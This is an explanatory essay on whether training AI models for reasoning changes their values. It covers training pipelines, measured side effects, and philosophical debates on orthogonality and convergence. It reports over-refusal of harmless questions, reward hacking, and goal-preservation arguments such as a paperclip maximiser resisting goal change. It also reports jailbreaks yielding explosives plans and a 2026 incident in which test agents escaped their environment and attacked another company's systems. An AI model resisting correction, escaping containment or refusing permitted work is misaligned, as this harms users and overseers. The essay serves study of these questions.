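# How gains in capability can change the values of AI systems

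## What capability, values and an unintended side effect mean here

Large language models are AI systems that learn to produce text from very large collections of writing. Developers train them in stages. Some stages add skill, while others shape how the models treat people and what they refuse to do. Training that improves a model's mathematics, code or logic may also unintentionally change its moral judgments, refusals, willingness to cooperate or honesty.

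Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, trained eight openly available models on school-level word problems with worked solutions. The material was only arithmetic, yet afterwards the models gave harmful answers to harmful requests more often, by about five percentage points on average. The models may have lost a habit of refusing, or become better at carrying out whatever a user asks. Neither is the same as a change in what they treat as acceptable.

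Capability means what a system can do. A capability gain is an improvement in what it can do, such as solving harder mathematics, whether the improvement comes from a larger model, more training or more time to think. An ethical disposition is a stable tendency to judge or act in a certain way when something moral is at stake. "Values" is short for these dispositions and implies nothing about inner experience.

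### How a reasoning model is made

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives its final answer. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of the training process, because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models for every stage.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the Olmo model learned to predict the next token, or fragment of text, across nearly six trillion tokens. Its developers then continued training it on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and general knowledge, and deliberately mixed in some instructions and reasoning traces. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably behave as an assistant. *DeepSeek-R1*, the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, states that the web pages used to train its base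 model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so that model may have picked up an assistant's manners as early as pretraining.

The next stage is instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect pairs of requests and good responses and adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make those responses more probable. Preference training usually follows. It uses a preferred and a rejected response to each request, and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Some methods first train a separate reward model on these comparisons, then train the original model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

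A further round of training, called reasoning post-training, turns an assistant into a reasoning model. One method is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, so that the model learns to imitate the working as well as the answer. Another is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where the model makes its own attempts and a program checks the results. In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, writes the solutions and a smaller one learns to imitate them. These methods overlap a good deal in practice. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), common open pipelines run supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, use distillation without reinforcement learning, or merge the weights of compatible models.

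The reinforcement step deserves a closer look, because its reward is so narrow. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of the released model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a procedure that samples 16 attempts at each question and scores each attempt for a correct answer and the required format. It then computes an advantage for attempt *i*:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

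Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reward did not depend on how the model reached its answers. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the general point that this kind of training reinforces any reasoning trace that yields a correct answer, which includes careless or evasive traces that happen to reach one.

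Developers don't always follow the textbook order of training stages. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The released DeepSeek-R1 started with a small set of cleaned-up reasoning examples, then went through reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, supervised fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples (roughly three quarters of them reasoning), and a second, mixed round of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this the clearest documented recipe for a reasoning model, and Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models were trained in a similar way.

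### Where developers teach values on purpose

Developers can deliberately teach values at several of these steps. Anthropic has written a constitution that describes the values it intends its Claude models to have. The company uses the document at various stages of training, and Claude uses it to generate practice conversations and rank possible responses. Anthropic also admits that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document, which would be a simple case of the gap between intended and actual values.

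For the smaller of Olmo 3's two reasoning models, roughly 4% of the supervised examples (about 90,000 of 2.27 million) concern safety, as do about 6% of the 200,000 prompts in preference training. The reinforcement learning stage uses about 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category. Ettinger and colleagues also filtered the reasoning chains written by teacher models to remove Chinese political values, which suggests that a teacher model can pass on values along with problem-solving methods.

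DeepSeek trained a safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used preference-based rewards like this one only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its second round of reinforcement learning. More steps with these rewards risked reward hacking, where a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend.

Models also acquire values that nobody planned, well before reasoning training starts. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) infer a model's values, which can't be observed directly, from its stances, the positions it takes in particular answers. They put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to models at many points during training, and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. Most of the change in stances happened during supervised fine-tuning. When they trained a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a set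 of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first tenth of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, moved by 0.15 towards support instead. Neither dataset was designed to teach a view on immigration. Standard preference training afterwards changed the stances little, apparently because the preferred and rejected responses in common datasets take nearly the same stances. It did change them when the researchers used a dataset built so that the preferred and rejected responses took different stances.

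### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is the difference between a trained model and its matched baseline on a value measure that the training objective never mentioned. The matched baseline is the same model without the capability gain under study. If V is the measure, M the baseline and M′ the model after training, then:

side effect = V(M′) − V(M), where the objective that produced M′ does not include V

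Under this definition, a side effect can be good or bad. Olmo 3 Think 32B scored 68.8 on its developers' safety evaluation after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. The team later continued the same run to about 2,300 steps on the same data, which trained reasoning and included no safety prompts. In the resulting model, released as Olmo 3.1, the safety score rose to 83.6, and scores on competition mathematics rose as well.

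The condition in the definition is strict. Few real training runs meet it completely, and even this one does not clearly meet it. A fifth of the prompts were general chat, and another language model graded the quality of those answers. That grader may well score a polite refusal higher than a recipe for poison, in which case safety was indirectly part of the objective.

### Three comparisons and what each leaves uncontrolled

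Studies of side effects compare a model with thinking on and off, a model before and after training, or small models with large ones.

Turning thinking on or off doesn't change the weights, so any difference must arise while the model is answering. Yan and colleagues did this with four Qwen3 models, and harmful answers became more common in all of them, rising from 7.6% to 23.1% in the 32-billion-parameter model. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, suppressed the reasoning of Olmo 3 Think by filling in an empty thinking block. They call this an out-of-distribution intervention, meaning that it gives the model input unlike its training data. Accuracy fell by 8% to 32% depending on the benchmark, so a changed moral answer in this condition could come from confusion. The switch also doesn't always change capability much. In one of the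 Qwen3 models, mathematical accuracy hardly moved (41.7% against 42.1%), while harmful answers nearly doubled.

A worse problem is that an on/off comparison cannot detect changes that training has already fixed in the weights. On PRISM, a collection of questions about contested values, Olmo 3 Think's answers varied 78% less in meaning than the base model's, and suppressing the chain of thought restored none of that variety. A researcher who only compared Olmo 3 Think with and without its chain of thought would have reported no effect.

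Comparing a model before and after training does reveal such changes. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for supervised traces, reinforcement learning and distillation, pairing each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned baseline. The comparison doesn't control for other effects of training, such as changes in the length and tone of answers, or the forgetting that any further training can cause. A control run helps. In the one Yan and colleagues used, the models only copied text from the same problems, and there was almost no change in harmful answers. The choice of baseline also matters. Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, is not a true "before" model for Olmo 3 Think because, as Karouzos and colleagues point out, its training began from an early version of Think. Comparing DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek's ordinary assistant would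 mix the effect of reasoning training with that of the safety rewards in R1's final training steps.

Size comparisons are the easiest to run, since many developers release a family of models together, but they are the weakest evidence about cause. Models in a family can differ in data and recipe as well as size, and they can also be alike for reasons unrelated to size. Ettinger and colleagues note that the smaller Qwen3 models were distilled from the largest, so a small model may reproduce the largest model's moral answers. A trend can also disappear when a setting changes, as it did in Yan and colleagues' Qwen3 results. With thinking off, the rate of harmful answers fell steadily with size, from 15.4% to 9.8% to 7.6% for the 4-, 8- and 32-billion-parameter models. With thinking on, the rates were 22.9%, 15.7% and 23.1%, which show no consistent trend.

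### Four levels at which a value can be read

Wording is the easiest level to observe but the least reliable guide to content. It covers phrasing, length, format and the reasons a model states, including those in its chain of thought. When Karouzos and colleagues asked Olmo 3 Think for stories, it used a wider range of words than its base model but told stories that were more alike. A measure of lexical variety rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80, while a measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

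A verdict is the answer to a moral question, such as whether an act is wrong. Verdicts are harder to score when a model declines to give them. Kini and colleagues found that, among the models trained on reasoning traces, accuracy on short ethical scenarios fell from 59% to 26%, while refusals on the same harmless questions rose from under 1% to 83%. (The 26% and 83% add up to more than 100%, so the two measures must overlap or have different denominators.) Most of the fall in accuracy could come from the refusals, and a refusal does not show that a model's moral views have changed.

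Conduct is what a model does when its output has consequences, such as whether it writes a fraudulent letter, shares a private address or spends money from an account it controls. The harmful answers that Yan and colleagues counted are conduct in a weak sense, since the model only produced text in a test.

The remaining level is internal representation, the pattern of activity inside the network while it processes a request. Researchers examine it with a probe. In a simple version, they subtract the average activity for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, then measure how far new activity points in the resulting direction. Using this method, Yan and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model with thinking on still distinguished harmful from harmless requests internally. But the signals for refusing and complying were no longer clearly separate within its chain of thought, and the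 model no longer acted reliably on the distinction.

### Value shift, surface change and expression effect

A value shift is a change in a system's dispositions that appears across wordings, formats and situations, and in what the system does as well as what it says. A surface change alters phrasing, stated reasons, answer format or refusal habits, but not the underlying choices. An expression effect is a change in behaviour that occurs because a more capable system can now act on dispositions it already had.

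Suppose a shop uses a model to keep its books, and some customers pay the same bill twice without noticing. The shop then replaces the model with a version with extra training in mathematics.

| Level | Before training | Surface change | Value shift | Expression effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "The money belongs to the customer" | A page of numbered points about duties and costs | Perhaps the old phrase, perhaps a new one | As before |
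| Verdict | Keeping the money is wrong | As before | Keeping it is acceptable, under every phrasing of the question | As before |
| Conduct | Refunds the double payments it finds, but misses those split over several invoices | As before | Books the surplus as income | Finds the split payments and refunds them too |
| Internal representation | A probe for dishonesty responds to keeping the money | As before | The probe no longer responds to it | As before for dishonesty; better at matching invoices |

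The model gave more refunds because it had become better at arithmetic. Someone who counted only the refunds would wrongly conclude that it had become more generous, and someone who read only its stated reasons might mistake the numbered points for a new ethics.

Refusals are hard to classify in this scheme. When a model stops refusing a certain kind of request, the change is superficial if the model still judges the act to be wrong and still avoids it in settings where no stock refusal is available. If it also begins to do such things unprompted, a value shift is the better description. Telling the two cases apart requires tests in more than one format, not just a single rate of harmful answers.

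An expression effect can also be harmful. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that users can jailbreak the model into producing, for instance, plans for making explosives, and that its stronger reasoning makes such plans more workable. A weaker model that was just as ready to comply would have produced a plan that failed.

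## Arguments about whether better reasoning should change a system's ends

Philosophers have long argued about whether an agent's reasoning can improve without changing its ends, as when a bookkeeping model gets better at arithmetic but keeps the same attitude to other people's money. An end, or final goal, is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is only a step towards a final one. Myers and Everett point out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that people often assume, without saying so, that a better-performing AI system will also be more moral.

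A machine can be said to have goals without implying that it has a mind. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a 2013 paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong informally counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. By this test, a system that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has making ice cream among its goals.

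### The case for independence

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Reason can discover what is true and how to achieve a result, but a desire has to supply the end. Someone who learns that a medicine cures fever will take it only if they want to be well. Hume accepted that, on this view, a person who would rather see the world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger makes no error of reasoning. If he was right, better reasoning improves the choice of means but does not change final ends.

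In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to machines. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He pictures intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, on which each point is a possible agent. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. On this view, a highly intelligent machine could pursue nothing except counting grains of sand or making paperclips.

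Bostrom argues that the thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone can't motivate action. Even if some beliefs can, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them. A highly intelligent agent might also not form those beliefs, or a machine might be built so differently from us that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs and desires. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. His preference may be irrational in some rich sense of the word, but he can still be an excellent planner.

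Armstrong thinks the thesis is false if read literally, so he defends a narrower version. An agent that wants to be less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and a goal so complex that describing it takes five planets' worth of material would cripple any agent that had it. Setting these cases aside, he starts from AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but he imagines a similar agent, with goal G, trying to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G. Anyone who thinks no such machine is possible must believe that this designer would fail, that a human society with a million years and huge resources would also fail, and that no pattern of reinforcement learning could ever produce the machine.

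His argument about superintelligent systems that people might build uses an "oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. A human-level system with goal G can query the oracle about each available action and pick the one that serves G best. Together they form a superintelligent system with goal G, whatever G is. Rejecting this conclusion requires believing that only systems with certain goals can predict accurately, which is hard to believe.

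The oracle argument works well for a machine whose planner and goal are separate parts. A language model learns both in the same weights, so developers cannot simply replace one goal with another. Armstrong acknowledges that neural networks lack a separate goal component, and he claims only that his arguments make the thesis more likely for agents people could build.

### Why a capable agent might protect its goals

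In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems will tend to protect their goals from change unless something counteracts the tendency. Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity.

The reasoning is short. Suppose an agent has the final goal U and considers replacing it with U′. It needs a standard for the decision, and at that moment the only standard it has is U. It will therefore switch only if:

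E[U | adopt U′] > E[U | keep U]

Here E[U | …] is how much U the agent expects to achieve under each option. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, applies this comparison to a paperclip-maximising machine that is considering whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. If it switched goals, it would make fewer paperclips, so it keeps its current one.

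A system can sometimes serve its current goal better by changing it. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI threatens to destroy a paperclip-maximizing machine and every paperclip it finds, but offers to maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips if the machine rewrites its goal. The machine agrees because this will result in more paperclips. Bostrom lists more ordinary reasons for an agent to change its goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its commitments so that partners will trust it, or it might already have the goal of becoming a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

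An agent can preserve its goals only if it has a stable final goal, can foresee that a change would alter its later conduct, and can do something about it. A language model in ordinary training may not fully meet any of these conditions. A procedure outside the model adjusts its weights, so the model could protect a disposition only through the outputs that the procedure scores. Its dispositions also may not add up to one final goal. People are often content to let their values drift, and Bostrom suggests that this may be because they don't know precisely what those values are. He gives the example of someone who decides to have a child and expects to come to love it for its own sake, though they may not care much about children now. A model with many loosely connected dispositions may resemble that person more than the paperclip machine.

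### Three claims that share one name

People who discuss orthogonality often run together three different claims:

- Possibility: for almost any final goal and any level of intelligence, there could be an agent that has both.
- Statistical independence: among the systems that developers actually train, a system's capability tells us nothing about its values.
- Inertness: an agent's reasoning never changes its final ends.

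Bostrom and Armstrong defend the orthogonality thesis as a claim about what is possible: in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom adds in a note that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes. Armstrong says he is not trying to show that an agent's intelligence and goals vary freely as it develops.

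Even if every combination of capability and values is possible, the two can still be correlated. Suppose that of 100 trained systems, 45 are capable and honest, 5 are capable and dishonest, 5 are weak and honest, and 45 are weak and dishonest. Every combination exists, but 90% of the capable systems are honest, compared with 10% of the weak ones. Swapping the numbers of honest and dishonest systems at each level of capability would make capability go with dishonesty instead, and every combination would still exist.

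Possibility doesn't imply inertness either, because it concerns which agents can exist, not what happens to one agent over time. A system could start in any of the four groups and move to another as it reasons, and each group could still have members.

Capability and values can also be correlated when reasoning doesn't change a system's ends, because the same training data may teach both. For example, Olmo 3's developers filtered political values out of its reasoning data. An experiment that finds coupling (a dependence of values on capability) therefore doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, and the thesis is no reason to dismiss the experiment. Armstrong treats the thesis, for people who design AI systems, mainly as a warning that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

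### The case for convergence

Some philosophers expect better reasoners to arrive at the same, morally better ends. The simplest argument for this has three premises:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what any particular agent wants.
2. A sufficiently good reasoner will find them.
3. An agent that finds them will be motivated to act on them, strongly enough to outweigh its other goals.

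If all three are true, a sufficiently good reasoner will act morally. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, although he thinks it deserves a probability above zero.

#### Are there moral truths?

Moral realism, the view that there are moral truths, is fairly popular among metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. Dung's 2024 paper *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, in which about 65% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards realism and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism.

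Parfit tried to answer the most common objection, that careful thinkers disagree about morality. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival theories (Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism) lead to the same principles, and that people would largely agree under ideal conditions for thinking. Such agreement would be some evidence of a common truth, but people could also agree because they share a human psychology, which a machine may lack.

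Following moral truths might not be good for people. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A superintelligence that followed it would convert matter into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains would be an inefficient use of that matter.

#### Would a better reasoner find them?

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may take people further than they intended. He argues that someone who defends their conduct to a group has to give reasons that others could accept, and "because it benefits me" is not one. The same demand then applies to favoring one's family, one's nation and finally one's species, so concern spreads to every being that can suffer.

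Singer's "escalator of reason" argument, that reasoning leads people to widen their moral concern, applies only to those who already feel bound to justify their conduct to others. Impartiality alone also doesn't lead to kindness, since an agent could consistently hold that everyone, including itself, ought to make paperclips.

The philosopher Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, offers a different reason to expect moral ability from intelligent systems. He suggests that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other, and he cites cognitive deficits in psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, it would be hard to remove moral sensitivity from a generally intelligent system without damaging its other abilities. This would not refute the claim that amoral superintelligence is possible, but it would make such a system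 unlikely by default. Researchers could test the idea on models by training one ability and measuring the other, which makes it more useful here than most of the philosophical arguments.

Railton's evidence would at most show that capable systems are good at moral thinking. Dung replies that orthogonality concerns a system's goals, not its moral ability, so a superintelligence could write the best ethics papers ever published without being motivated to follow their advice.

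#### Would moral knowledge motivate it?

Moral internalism is the view that moral judgement brings motivation with it. Its strong form holds that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something must have some motivation to do it. In the survey that Dung cites, about 41% of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards its opposite, externalism. Many internalists accept only a conditional version, in which the link holds for people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine may be neither. Many also accept that other motives can outweigh the moral one. If they can, the convergence argument fails, because it needs a moral motive strong enough to outweigh the others.

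Dung's main objection applies even to strong internalism. He considers an amoralist, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice but feels no pull to follow it. Strong internalists don't deny that such people exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, because the words lack their usual connection to motivation. Internalism is therefore a view about what counts as a moral judgement. If a machine declares that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, an internalist can conclude that the declaration was insincere, but that doesn't make the machine any safer.

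This objection seems to defeat the simple form of the argument. It also matters for tests of language models, because no philosophical theory of judgement guarantees that a model will act in line with its judgements.

#### The Kantian alternative

Immanuel Kant tried to ground morality in the nature of rational agency itself. On his view, a person who makes a false promise relies on a practice that could not survive if everyone did the same, so their will is inconsistent. Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) makes a more explicit argument of this kind. Gewirth argues that any agent acting for a purpose needs freedom and a degree of well-being, whatever that purpose is, so it must claim a right to them. Its only ground for the claim is that it is an agent with purposes, so consistency requires it to grant the same right to every other agent. The computer scientist András Kornai took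 this argument as a starting point for AI morality.

The doubtful step is the one from needing something to claiming a right to it. A chess program needs electricity to win, but it need not claim that anyone owes it electricity. An agent that never claims a right does not contradict itself by ignoring the rights of others. A 2015 essay on Oxford University Press's blog adds that Kantian convergence, if it exists, would cover only rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values. A machine could be extremely effective at changing its surroundings without any of these.

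In *The Singularity*, a 2010 philosophical analysis of what happens when machines surpass human intelligence, Chalmers argues that designers' control over a machine's values depends on whether Hume or Kant is right about reason and values. If Hume is right, designers can hope to choose the machine's values, and have to choose well. They have less control if Kant is right, but a more rational machine should then have better values.

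#### Convergence against the designers' wishes

Armstrong also objects directly to the conclusion that all superintelligent systems would converge on a small set of goals. They would have to do so even when their builders knew about the effect and tried to prevent it, so a criminal gang that set out to build a superintelligent criminal would have to fail every time. He asks why failures to instil a goal should lead to one common result, when accidents and faulty programming would more naturally produce a wide range of goals.

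He finds it more plausible that any superintelligence people could build would be unable to have some kinds of goal, and calls this weaker claim "Incompleteness". His objections don't rule out an even weaker tendency, in which ordinary training usually moves the goals of capable systems in one direction but a determined developer can prevent it. The experiments on language models are evidence about this kind of tendency.

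### Whether "intelligence" is used in two senses

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the standard argument that AI threatens human survival. They reconstruct it from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different sense in each.

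The prediction of superintelligence is about general intelligence, meaning human-like but greater ability across virtually all domains. Orthogonality is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve given goals. Human general intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them, sometimes on ethical grounds. In theory, a system with only instrumental intelligence might be safe to combine with any goal. But it's unclear why such a system, for example a chess program with no information about the world outside the board, would ever take account of anything beyond its task.

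Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary, vastly improved program for the board game Go. People who warn about AI risk expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, but they don't expect it to realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why, if the program can step back from the game far enough to realise the first two things, it could not also realise the third.

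Häggström answers that the program can consider the thought that something matters more than winning at Go, but may not accept it, because an intelligent system is good at rejecting falsehoods. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", the thought is false from the program's position. If the phrase has an objective meaning that should move any agent, the objection again needs the three premises of the convergence case. He admits that his defence is partly circular, since it assumes that a superintelligent agent can have a stable final goal of this kind.

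Dung makes a similar distinction between being able to reconsider a goal and having a motive to change it. Humans do change their goals, but he suggests that their final goals may really be basic drives, like those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This seems unconvincing, because people also give up religions, careers and political causes that they had pursued for their own sake, and it's hard to believe that all of these were just means to eating and breathing. His other reply, that humans and AI systems may differ in this respect, is easier to accept.

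An incident in July 2026 weakened one part of the complaint. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, found that some of the tasks had no legitimate solution and that hundreds of agents took part. The agents looked well beyond their assigned tasks, and whatever capacity for ethical reflection they had did not prevent the attack. A system can therefore look more widely for ways to raise its score without questioning whether to pursue the score. We cannot tell from the incident whether more capable systems would behave better.

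Müller and Cannon are still right that the two senses need to be treated separately. Language models learn from human writing, which contains much reflection on ends, and they can easily write sentences of both kinds from the Go example. It is still unclear which of those sentences affect what a model does.

### Positions between independence and convergence

Häggström, following a suggestion by Armstrong, describes a range of possibilities between the two extremes. In this picture, a system's goal is a point that moves through a space of possible goals as the system reflects. If a round of reflection turns a goal g into F(g), the point comes to rest where F(g) = g. Most goals are resting points under orthogonality, while the only one under the Moral Realism Tall Order is the goal that true morality prescribes. There could also be several resting points, or none, in which case the goal never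 settles.

If reflection has several possible resting points, where a system ends up depends heavily on its starting values. Each resting point has a basin of attraction, the set of starting values from which reflection leads to it. Two models with almost the same values could start in different basins and end up with very different values. Developers would then have to make sure that a system starts in a good basin before its reasoning becomes strong.

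#### The obliqueness thesis

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor defends another middle position in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She thinks that values are neither independent of intelligence nor fully determined by it, much as an oblique line is neither perpendicular nor parallel to another. On her account, realistic agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay fixed, because some parts of an agent are a mixture of the two. For instance, if a system becomes more capable and abandons a concept that one of its goals depends on, that goal cannot stay exactly as it was.

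This thesis fits what we know of neural networks better than a diagram with intelligence and goals on independent axes, since training adjusts the same weights for every purpose. But it leaves open how much values might change as intelligence grows, and whether they would become better, worse or merely stranger. A defender of Bostrom can accept it, because it is about how agents develop, while Bostrom's argument is about which agents are possible. He also mentions that an agent whose picture of the world changes might translate its old goal into the new terms, which would limit the drift if the agent is organised enough to attempt it.

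Reinforcement learning gives some evidence that a system's skill and goals can be independent. Dung points out that researchers can train the same kind of system to maximise almost any reward, and that game-playing systems become very good at earning points in pointless ways, such as moving in circles forever. He leaves open whether training on almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence. If it couldn't, only certain rewards could produce a superintelligence, which would indirectly limit the goals it could have. The evidence from games applies only partly to language models, which learn from human text before they are trained on any reward.

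#### Capabilities that generalise further than alignment

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argued in 2022 that capabilities generalise further than alignment, the match between a system's goals and those its developers intended. He argues that skill at prediction and planning has a common core that is useful almost everywhere, and that practical failures expose mistakes in it, as when a bridge built on bad arithmetic collapses. Nothing corrects a mistaken value in the same way. Soares therefore expects that when a system's abilities extend to new kinds of problem, its good behaviour will not extend with them. He compares this with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants. People later applied their intelligence to problems that had played no part in that selection, and invented contraception.

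Critics have several answers. Evolution could not inspect its results and correct them, whereas developers can test a model and retrain it. Language models learn about harm and consent from the same text that teaches them everything else, so their grasp of values may extend to new situations along with their other knowledge. And if abilities grow gradually, developers have time to notice failures. Soares's supporters can reply that a model may understand values without being committed to them, the same gap Dung found between moral understanding and motivation. The point about gradual growth is harder for them to answer, because Soares's argument is most worrying if the change is sudden.

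On Soares's account, a model's values need not change. Its good dispositions may have been narrower than tests suggested, and greater ability takes it into situations that reveal this. That is closer to an expression effect than to a value shift, although counting harmful acts would not distinguish the two.

### Evidence from human reasoners

Humans are the only general reasoners with a long record, and both sides cite them as evidence. Armstrong lists scientists whose ethics ranged from the humanitarian (Darwin) to the vindictive (Newton), including some who did evil. One brilliant person who did evil is enough to support the claim that high intelligence can coexist with bad values, but the list can't establish that intelligence and values are statistically independent, because Armstrong picked the examples for their variety.

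In a summary of his paper for a wider readership, Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany. This is the right kind of evidence for a correlation, but it's weak. The regime drove out many leading scientists because they were Jewish, so we can learn little from their opposition about the effects of intelligence. Armstrong's list also includes the physicist Philipp Lenard and the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller, both committed Nazis.

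More systematic evidence comes from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, who studied whether professors of ethics behave better than their colleagues. In their best-known study, they surveyed ethicists, other philosophers and professors in unrelated fields at American universities. They asked respondents to rate how good or bad various kinds of conduct were, such as eating meat, voting, keeping in touch with one's mother and answering students' emails, and then to report their own behavior. They checked some of these reports, for example by looking up voting records and sending emails that appeared to come from students.

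Ethicists did not behave better overall than the other groups. Their opinions differed in places, most clearly on eating meat, which they condemned more often, but they were not clearly less likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. Years of moral reasoning seem to have affected their opinions more than their behavior.

The comparison has limits. Schwitzgebel and Rust did not follow people before and after they studied ethics, and those who choose the subject may differ from the start. Most professors also behave acceptably in everyday matters, which leaves little room for improvement. Expertise in ethics is not the same as general intelligence, either. Still, if moral reasoning had a large effect on conduct, it should have been visible among these people. Its absence gives some reason to doubt that a model will behave better because it argues better about ethics.

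### What each position predicts for a model

Suppose developers start with two versions of an assistant, one that tends to be honest with customers and one that tends to mislead them when this raises profits. Both then receive the same extra training in mathematics and become better at reasoning.

| Position | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility of any combination | No prediction about these two models | Proof that some goal cannot go with high capability |
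| Statistical independence | Over many such experiments, changes in honesty average out to zero | Changes in the same direction across many developers and datasets |
| Goal preservation | Each version keeps its ends, pursues them more skilfully and, where it can, resists later changes | A capable model with a stable goal that gives it up after argument alone |
| Convergence | The two versions become more alike, in conduct as well as verdicts | Large gains in reasoning that leave them as far apart as before |
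| Moral insight without motivation | Both may condemn deception more clearly, while the second goes on deceiving | Conduct that improves whenever verdicts do |
| Obliqueness | Values move, in a direction that depends on the starting point and on what the models learn | Large gains in capability with no movement in values |
| Capabilities generalise further than alignment | The first version stays honest in familiar settings but may fail in new ones | Honesty that carries over to new settings as well as skill does |

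The second assistant is more informative. Convergence and goal preservation can both explain an honest model staying honest, but they predict different outcomes for a dishonest model that learns to reason better. Even if that model became honest, moral truth would be only one possible explanation. Both versions would have learned from much the same human writing, and better reasoning might simply make them more likely to repeat its most common moral views.

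## Scale, consistency and the shape of preferences

Better logical reasoning could change an assistant's values even if it reveals no moral truths. A contradiction between opinions can be removed only by changing at least one of them. If extra training in mathematics makes a language model better at spotting contradictions and more likely to resolve them, some of its moral opinions may have to change.

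### One contradiction and four ways out

Suppose the shop's bookkeeping model accepts all of the following:

1. The shop must return a double payment, even if the customer never notices it.
2. The shop may keep the money left on a gift card that a customer has forgotten.
3. These two cases are morally alike, since in both the shop has a customer's money and has given nothing in return.
4. Whenever two cases are morally alike, the same verdict applies to both.

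Statements 1 to 3 are intuitions about particular cases, and statement 4 is a general principle. Any three can be true together, but not all four.

The model can restore consistency by dropping any one of these statements. It would pay back forgotten balances too if it dropped statement 2, or keep the double payments if it dropped statement 1. If it drops statement 3, it can keep both of its old verdicts, but it has to find a relevant difference between the cases, perhaps that the customer chose to buy the card and can still spend it. It could also reject statement 4, but then it could no longer argue from one case to another.

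Logic alone shows that at least one statement is false, but not which one. A sensible rule is to give up the statement one is least sure of, so the outcome depends on what the model believed at the start. If two models receive the same training in logic, but the first is surer of statement 1 and the second is surer of statement 2, the first may become more generous and the second less honest.

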